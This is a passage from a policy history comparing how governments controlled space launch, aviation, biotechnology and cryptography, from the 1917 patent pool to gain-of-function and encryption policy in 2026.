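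Competition lowered prices, but it did not end the government's reliance on one company. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded contracts worth $13.5 billion to SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, according to Albon's *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms* (2025). The contracts were meant to give the military three suppliers. In February 2026 a booster nozzle failed on ULA's new Vulcan rocket, and the Space Force stopped using it for military missions. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) describes a nine-month grounding. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in May.

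The work went to SpaceX. In July the Space Force ordered 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders*). In October it moved six more national security missions to the company, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). Vulcan flew again on 15 November with satellites for Amazon and failed about ten minutes after launch.

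SpaceX plans to use the Falcon 9 less and put its effort into Starship, a much larger rocket. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Quilty Space of a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. Quilty made that forecast before the November failure. The Space Force has said it is confident it can launch its missions in the coming months. In July it let two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, compete for military launches (Novelly, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*, 2026). But new launch companies average fewer than three flights a year in their first five years, so they won't relieve the shortage soon.

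The government had depended on one launch company before, when ULA had no competitor, but ULA got most of its income from the government. SpaceX got about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, according to the prospectus it published in May 2026. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, earned more adjusted profit than the whole company because other divisions lost money. Musk was to control 85% of the votes.

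SpaceX also owns satellites that armies use. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The next year the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the Pentagon more say over how the service worked there. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk said that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft that regularly carried NASA astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours.

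Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) describes two opposing risks for the company. A falling-out with the administration could lose it government business, while looking too close to the military could put off foreign customers. SpaceX still needs federal licences to launch rockets, use radio frequencies and export technology, but suspending its launch licence would also stop many of the military's own launches. Leung found that aerospace firms mostly did what the government wanted because it was such an important customer, and SpaceX fits that finding less well each year.

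### Aviation before Sputnik

Starting in 1957 leaves out half a century of aircraft-making, during which governments did more than fund, buy and license.

By 1917 the American aircraft industry was stuck in a patent dispute. The Wright company and its rival Glenn Curtiss held the key patents, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits if they built aircraft for the war. Congress set aside $1 million to buy the patents or take them with compensation. Government advisers instead pressed the manufacturers to put their patents into a common pool, which any member could use for a fee of $200 per aircraft. Companies kept their patents but could no longer stop other members from using them.

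The government also intervened in ownership. In 1934, after a scandal over airmail contracts, Congress forced companies that both built aircraft and ran airlines to split up. During the Second World War the government paid for most new aircraft factories and leased them to manufacturers, and in 1942 the Navy briefly seized the Brewster company for failing to deliver aircraft. From 1935 American manufacturers also needed a licence to export aircraft, including civilian ones.

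France went further in August 1936, when its new left-wing government passed a law to nationalise arms manufacturers. The government soon merged most of the companies that built aircraft bodies into six regional firms under state control, keeping some former owners, including Marcel Bloch and Henry Potez, as managers. Ministers distrusted private arms profits and thought small, scattered workshops could not supply a modern air force. Output stayed low until large orders arrived in 1938, so nationalisation alone did not solve the production problem. The state firms lasted, however, and part of the Alcatel business that gained so much from the American satellite rules came from Aérospatiale, a state company descended from the 1936 mergers.

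Including these years changes the lesson. The French government nationalised its country's warplane manufacturers even though it was by far their biggest customer, because it distrusted them and thought they were failing. The firms had little power to resist because the government was their main customer. A history that begins with Sputnik suggests instead that a government which buys most of an industry's output will leave the firms in private hands, because it can get what it wants through contracts.

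The earlier start also changes what kind of technology aerospace appears to be. Leung calls it defence-first, meaning that the state first pursued it for military ends. That is fair for rockets, but aircraft were civilian-first. The Wright brothers paid for their experiments out of their bicycle business, and the War Department turned them down when they offered it their machine in 1905.

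## Biotechnology, from research rules to biosecurity law

The American government's influence over biotechnology came from paying for the science, mostly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research. It was neither the industry's biggest customer, as it was in space, nor the only owner of a key material, as it was of enriched uranium under the 1946 Act. When scientists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, NIH wrote safety rules and made them a condition of its grants. The rules bound universities, which needed the money, but not companies that did not take it. Congress tried to close that gap in 1977 and 1978 but failed, and it remains open for most research.

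The armed forces had little reason to step in because President Nixon had ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons came into force in March 1975.

### A pause the scientists called themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the wider alarm to a conference in June 1973, where the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA from different sources so that the pieces would stick together, forming recombinant DNA. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy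 put Berg in charge.

In its July 1974 report, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. The committee could not enforce the request, but scientists complied.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Deliberate misuse was not on the agenda. The scientists settled on two kinds of protection. Physical containment meant better-sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant using microbes too weak to survive outside one. Riskier experiments needed more protection, and a few had to wait.

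Most of those present were molecular biologists, and few knew much about epidemics. When a British bacteriologist asked one panel which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they admitted to very little experience. On the third evening lawyers described the lawsuits that could follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, thinks the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Only four or five voted against the final statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause.

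The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

### Rules that came with the money

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent the rest of 1975 ranking experiments by potential danger. Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The committee advised, the director decided, and a small NIH office interpreted the rules and handled approvals. Each university set up a biosafety committee.

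NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories and could only decide which research to fund and on what terms. A university that accepted a grant had to follow the guidelines or risked losing the money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approvals, and NIH took away some of his funding. That was a serious penalty for an academic, but a drug company that paid for its own experiments had no grant to lose, and NIH could neither inspect its laboratories nor fine it.

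*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists the failure to cover research without government sponsorship among the main objections to the draft NIH guidelines. NIH could extend the rules only through conditions on research funding. The first version bound only research that NIH supported, and the other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). From 1979, an institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA work had to apply the rules to all its recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for it.

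Cities could regulate companies as well as universities. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for seven months. In February 1977 it allowed them under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, which applied to everyone working in the city, including companies. The rules did not drive the industry away. In late 1980 the Genetics Institute, a company founded by a Harvard biochemist, planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules, and met local opposition. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston-area industry, uses the company's experience to explain why firms came to prefer places with known rules to places with none.

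### The bills of 1977 and 1978

In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* treated a federal law covering company laboratories as impending. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new statute could extend the recombinant DNA guidelines to all research. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts 12 bills on the subject in the 1977–78 Congress.

The simplest bill was a two-year stopgap in the House. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a staff memo to accompany it, Zimmerman explained why Congress could not simply extend the guidelines to everyone. The guidelines' administrative provisions worked through grant applications, so companies needed a separate procedure. The law also had to give someone the right to enter private laboratories and set a penalty for people with no grant to lose. The bill gave these powers to the health secretary and set the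 fine at $5,000.

Zimmerman also wrote that the House and Senate subcommittees, the White House, NIH and a clear majority of scientists agreed that the guidelines were sound and should cover private work. The bills failed anyway, and he blamed scientists who misunderstood them and the many amendments about procedure.

The most bitter dispute was over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard, still angry about the Cambridge moratorium, wanted federal rules to prevail. Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, reported in June 1978 that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the main Senate bill, defended the right of local governments to set stricter rules, and was reportedly losing interest in his own bill. Many scientists wanted no law at all. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian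 Bargain* reports that 137 delegates to a June 1977 conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill.

The case for a law was also getting weaker. At a workshop that month, specialists reviewed the evidence on whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ and concluded that this was very unlikely. Berg and other scientists who had warned about the risk now thought they had overstated it.

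The health department considered using its existing power to control communicable diseases, but its lawyers feared that this would exceed its authority. No bill passed. The guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and the health secretary asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use the powers they already had over industry. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1991 Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines governed private as well as public work, though no statute had extended them to private work.

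### Patents and private money

In 1980 the government helped the biotechnology industry more than it had previously restrained it. In June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, could patent a bacterium he had altered to break down crude oil. The patent office had refused him a patent because the bacterium was alive. In December Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own and license inventions they had made with federal money.

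Investors had put about $600 million into small genetic engineering firms by 1980. Cetus, a California company, raised $108 million in 1981, then a record for an initial public offering. The number of American biotechnology patents rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993. Scientists who moved to companies were no longer bound by the grant conditions.

The government still controlled what these firms could sell. The first genetically engineered drug, human insulin, needed FDA approval, which it received in 1982. In 1986 the White House divided oversight of the industry's products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture, mostly under existing laws.

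The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, showed the limit of grant conditions again in the 1990s. Its scientists agreed in 1996 to put their data in the public domain. In 1998 a private rival, Celera, set out to sequence the genome faster, sell subscriptions to the data and patent genes of interest. The public project sped up and kept releasing its data for free. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

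### After the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the time federal law regulated shipping the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, but not keeping them. Congress had passed that law in 1996, after a white supremacist bought plague bacteria by mail order.

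The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people from handling select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal record and, unless they were permanent residents, citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002 another law required every laboratory holding select agents to register, and the FBI began screening each person with access. Unregistered possession carried up to five years in prison.

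These laws apply to companies, universities and private individuals, regardless of who funds the work. Congress passed them in nine months, whereas in the 1970s it considered a $5,000 fine for two years and passed nothing.

Researchers soon learned that the government would prosecute them. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing. A jury cleared him of lying about the vials but convicted him of financial offences and of illegally sending plague samples to Tanzania. He received a two-year sentence.

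The new rules did not address the crime very well. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a ban on foreign researchers would not have stopped him. Meanwhile, NIH's spending on biodefence rose from $53 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2007, and more people gained access to the agents the laws were meant to restrict.

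### The H5N1 papers and the funding pause

In 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, on the advice of a National Academies committee that had listed seven kinds of experiment worth reviewing for possible misuse. The board could advise but could not censor anyone.

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. In December the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. The request was voluntary, like the prepublication review that cryptographers had accepted in the 1980s. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it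 lasted a year.

A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government used a stronger power than the board had, requiring Fouchier to apply for an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. He objected, but applied and received the licence.

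In March 2012 Washington responded with another grant condition, requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax, and in July workers found forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill. That October, after these accidents, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to catch. The pause never covered privately funded research. In December 2017 the White House lifted it and replaced it with a review before funding.

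### The rules of 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments needing review. On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an order that called for a new policy to replace it and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Many of his supporters suspected that COVID-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory that had received American grant money. Investigators still disagree about where the virus came from.

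The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work likely to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities instead of banning research that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

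Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must now also look for privately funded work of this kind in their own laboratories and report it each year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require a new statute, as federal agencies also concluded in 1977.

The new system was not yet running in early December 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until detailed rules exist. The deadlines for the review body and the guidance were 18 October and 17 November, and there was no sign that agencies had met either. The select agent laws remain in force.

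NIH also plans to retire the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft replacement, in *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural germs and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to all such biomedical laboratory research at any institution with any NIH funding, and NIH asked how to encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October.

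### What set off new controls

Attacks and accidents explain the timing of these controls better than the industry's economic importance does. Biotechnology grew from almost no sales in 1976 to about $20 billion worldwide in 1999, and over those years the government relaxed its research rules and strengthened patents. The industry's economic importance did change policy, but in firms' favor. The government tightened control after the anthrax letters, the H5N1 papers and the accidents of 2014.

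The failed bills of the 1970s fit this pattern, since nobody had been hurt and Congress dropped a widely shared aim over procedure. But two facts weaken them as evidence. The industry was tiny in 1977, so the bills' failure is a poor guide to how Congress treats an economically important technology. The evidence of danger was also shrinking while Congress debated, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proven generally safe. Congress might have acted without an accident if the research had continued to look dangerous.

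Other episodes do not fit the pattern of rules following actual harm at all. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill, but Congress passed no comparable law. The 1976 guidelines and the 2012 review policy each followed a warning about what might happen.

The difference probably lies in who has to agree. NIH or the White House can change grant terms without Congress, and fear of an accident has been enough to make them do it. Only a statute can bind companies that take no federal money, and Congress passed a strong one only after people had died in an attack. This weakens the suggestion in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) that this model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but very risky.

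COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, far more than any event that led to the earlier controls, yet Congress has still not extended the research rules to private laboratories. A disaster whose cause is disputed seems to influence legislation much less than an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters.

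## Cryptography and the end of a state near-monopoly

Cryptography is the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1960s the US government dominated the field almost as completely as it had nuclear energy in the 1940s, though no statute gave it that position. President Truman set up the National Security Agency (NSA) by secret order in 1952 to read foreign communications and protect American ones. The agency employed most American cryptographers, and the government bought most American cipher machines. Hardly any serious work on the subject was openly published in the United States between 1949 and 1967.

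This arrangement lasted as long as few people outside government needed ciphers. Horst Feistel, a German-born cryptographer, ran a research group for the Air Force until the late 1950s, when the NSA seems to have had it closed. He tried again at Mitre, a defence research contractor, but gave up under what people there believed was NSA pressure. He then moved to IBM, which had Lloyds Bank as a customer. The bank was planning several hundred cash machines in London and feared that a gang with an accomplice in the telephone service could ring each machine and order it to pay out. Feistel's work for IBM led to the cipher that American banks later used.

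### What changed in 1976

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same key, and someone had to deliver it to them beforehand. Armies and embassies could send keys by courier, but a business with a million customers could not.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around the problem, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two mathematically related keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which its owner never shares, can unlock it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, known as RSA. RSA works because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but would need an impractically long time to work out the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that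 problems like this have no fast solution.

Public-key cryptography needed only mathematics and an ordinary computer, and copying it cost almost nothing, so the state had no equivalent of enriched uranium to own. MIT received 7,000 requests when it offered a report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, according to a history by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

Secrecy did not preserve the state's lead either. Researchers at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but American academics made the same discoveries independently.

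### Shaping the standard

The NSA's most successful early tool was its influence over the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the official federal cipher in 1977. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for designs and chose IBM's, but it had little expertise in cryptography and relied on the NSA to evaluate the submissions.

Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. An earlier IBM cipher had a 128-bit key, but DES had a 56-bit key. Diffie and Hellman suspected that the NSA had shortened the key so that it could break the cipher. In 1979 Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the claim that his agency had weakened DES "totally false". But according to the agency's declassified internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs used, the NSA had asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

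The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but did not tamper with the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The evidence on the design apart from the key length favours the agency. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), some of the NSA's changes strengthened DES against a form of attack that few outsiders knew about. The NSA appears to have wanted a cipher without hidden flaws that only a rich government could break by trying every key. That advantage lasted about twenty years, until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke DES in 1998 with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

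The NSA had less success in limiting who used DES. By 1986 it had certified more than 400 products containing DES, and it wanted companies to switch to secret ciphers inside tamper-proof chips. American banks had only recently paid for DES, and their foreign partners would not trust a secret American design. In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards renewed DES over the NSA's objections.

Congress had taken the banks' side in 1987 with the Computer Security Act, which put the Bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of civilian computer security standards. But the expertise stayed at the NSA, whose unclassified programme alone had about 300 people, while NIST had 16 working on the subject. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that let the NSA review proposed standards before the public saw them. NIST then wanted to make RSA the government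 standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a document. It adopted an NSA design instead, although most of the companies that commented opposed it.

### Inventors, conferences and grants

The agency was much less successful when it tried to stop people from publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional society that was about to host a conference on the new ciphers and warned that the talks might break arms export law. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised Hellman to speak in place of his two students, because a tenured professor would be easier to defend in court. Hellman gave the talks, and the government took no action.

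The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy orders on people who apply for patents. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, was ordered to tell nobody but federal agents how it worked. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the penalty for disobeying was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and that the order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap telephone scrambler. Davida and the engineers went public. The government withdrew his order in June 1978 and theirs in October.

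Even without the publicity, secrecy orders would have been a weak tool against academics. They apply only to inventors who seek patents, and a mathematician who just wants to publish a theorem has no reason to seek one. Davida's university had already issued his work as a report.

Inman then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it existed. The NSA's history calls the proposal "dead on arrival" in Congress. The Carter administration was sympathetic to academic freedom and wanted to reduce the Pentagon's powers.

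The National Institutes of Health had used its research grants to set rules for gene-splicing, but the main funder of academic cryptography, the National Science Foundation (NSF), did not want to restrict the field. The NSF let the NSA comment on grant proposals but reserved the right to ignore the comments. The NSA had let one of Rivest's proposals through because its wording was too general to reveal the threat. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund Adleman itself, but he refused because he feared it would classify his work. The NSF funded him on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days before he published them. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest and negotiated a milder one.

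### Voluntary review

Inman finally tried asking for cooperation. A nine-member committee of academics and the NSA's lawyer rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. Nobody had to take part or comply. Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, partly because he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory.

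The NSA's review of cryptography papers remained voluntary, and for some years it worked smoothly. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA objected to two, and the authors resolved both cases with the agency. But the NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, which a voluntary scheme could not prevent. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox to withhold a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but someone who opposed the request put the paper on the internet, and the NSA gave up.

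Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme fell apart after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied, but the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect.

### Encryption as a weapon of war

Export licensing was the strongest tool and lasted the longest. Encryption was on the State Department's munitions list, so a company needed a licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. The department based its decisions on the NSA's advice. Decisions could take months, the reasons were often secret, and companies could not appeal.

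In 1992 the US government offered software makers faster export approval if they limited keys to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Even weak encryption hinders an intelligence agency if everyone uses it, because the agency has to decide in a fraction of a second which messages are worth recording.

The rules applied only to exports, but they also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, or to show foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many firms therefore sold the weak version everywhere. The government never seriously asked Congress to restrict encryption at home, but the export rules had part of the same effect.

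Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their judgment carries some weight because both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. But the policy was easier to maintain while few people wanted encryption. Inman recalled that there was little demand outside governments even when good systems became available.

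Some of the damage long outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using those keys.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES, and the government worried that its wiretaps would stop working. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip called Clipper that would encrypt calls with an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. The cipher was much stronger than DES, but each chip had a built-in key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. Every call would also carry a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key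 and decode the call.

Clipper was voluntary, so the government encouraged its use by promising easier export licences, and the Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices from AT&T. All but two of the 320 public comments NIST received on the plan were hostile. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a telephone that the American government could tap. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked for AT&T, recalls two other early objections. Criminals had no reason to use a system that the police had announced they could read, and Clipper required expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software.

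In 1994 Blaze also found that the chip checked the identifying block with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could generate random blocks until a false one passed. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not decode it. NIST had made Clipper an official standard that February, yet customers other than the Justice Department bought fewer than 8,000 devices.

The government tried again in 1996 by proposing that private companies hold the spare keys. Firms that promised to build such systems could export DES products for two years. A group of leading cryptographers warned in 1997 that any large store of spare keys would be expensive and a target for thieves. Few firms adopted the idea, and in September 1998 the government relaxed the export rules anyway.

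### Why the controls fell

Philip Zimmermann, an independent programmer, showed that export licensing could do little to control free software. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government began investigating him in 1993 and dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's full source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Prosecutors would have had to argue that exporting the electronic copy was a crime although exporting the book was not.

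In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court, arguing that requiring a licence to publish his code was censorship in advance. He won in the trial court and then, in May 1999, before three appeal judges. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. The case therefore has less legal force than people often assume when they cite it as having established that code is speech. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were unlawful.

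Foreign competition weakened the case for export controls. By the mid-1990s an industry survey found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded 33 countries to keep some controls on products with keys longer than 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted satellite communications, and many Europeans concluded that it was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended most controls on encryption exports to its members and close trading partners.

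Internet commerce gave millions of people a reason to want encryption, because shoppers needed to send card numbers safely. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, which most critics had expected to support the government, concluded that widespread encryption would do more good than harm. In 1999 a House bill to free encryption exports passed all five committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would make similar changes.

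*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, argues that industry's warning that key escrow would limit the global growth of American technology companies decided the policy's fate. The warning was clearly important, but the satellite industry made the same argument in the same years and lost. President Clinton moved both commercial satellites and most commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996. Congress returned satellites to the list in 1999, while encryption became almost free of export controls in 2000.

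The difference is probably that licensing could restrict access to satellites more effectively than access to encryption. Few companies made satellites, and a Chinese operator that could not get an American one had to find another manufacturer, whereas anyone refused a licence for American encryption could download PGP. In the satellite dispute, Congress could also blame two companies for a particular transfer to China, and there was no comparable scandal involving encryption exporters.

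The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export most mass-market products after a single government review, and people who posted free source code only had to notify the government. Licences were still required for many sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protected large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. By changing the rules itself, the administration also avoided a statute that would have restricted its power to change them back.

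### Access after 2000

New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* gives the usual account of the 1990s, that policymakers had clearly come to accept the benefits of strong encryption. This fairly describes public policy, even after the attacks of September 2001, when a senator called for new controls and dropped the idea within weeks. But in 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had kept looking for other ways to read encrypted messages.

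One was to influence standards again. In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-backed method for producing random numbers, which computers need to make keys. The next year, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method could secretly know how to predict its output. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make this method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

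The agency also got data from companies that could read their customers' messages. Under a programme called Prism, it collected emails and files from large internet firms. Some resisted, including Yahoo, which went to a secret court and lost. The government had threatened it there with a fine of $250,000 a day. Telephone companies were more willing. They seldom challenged demands for call records, and some gave the NSA access to undersea cables. A 1994 law also required them to build wiretapping into their networks.

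The NSA also tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres without asking the companies, and Google responded by encrypting its links. Public exposure of the surveillance then led firms that risked losing customers to change their behaviour. In 2014 Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, and WhatsApp began encrypting messages so that the company itself could not read them. In October 2015 President Obama decided not to seek a law against such designs.

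### Apple against the FBI

Two months later a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode. Apple had handed over the phone's older online backups, which it could read, but it could not read the phone itself.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by writing software that would switch off the phone's defences against guessing. These were an increasing delay after wrong attempts and an option to erase the phone after ten, among others. A computer could then try every passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger all its customers, and more than 40 technology companies supported it. In March the FBI withdrew its request because someone outside the government had sold it a way into the phone. The Justice Department's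 inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its options before going to court.

Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* presents the FBI's case against Apple as part of a struggle that began in the early 1990s. The demand was also new, because the FBI wanted Apple to make software that did not exist, whereas the export rules had limited what a company could sell. The FBI withdrew, so no higher court decided whether the government can compel a company to do this.

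### How much the state lost

The government lost control over who could develop, publish and use encryption. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and the foreign and US products did not differ in advertised strength. The government kept much of the access that the controls had protected, mostly through companies. But that access depends on companies being able to read the data, and it shrinks when a firm gives up that ability, as WhatsApp did.

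The government also came to want strong encryption for itself. In 2003 the NSA approved a public cipher, designed by two Belgians, for protecting classified American information. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that, in hindsight, he would have been more interested in getting good encryption to companies quickly, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. The wiretapping systems that the 1994 law required also created a security risk. In November 2024 American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied some of the information they had gathered for police under court orders.

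### Technologies that are mostly knowledge

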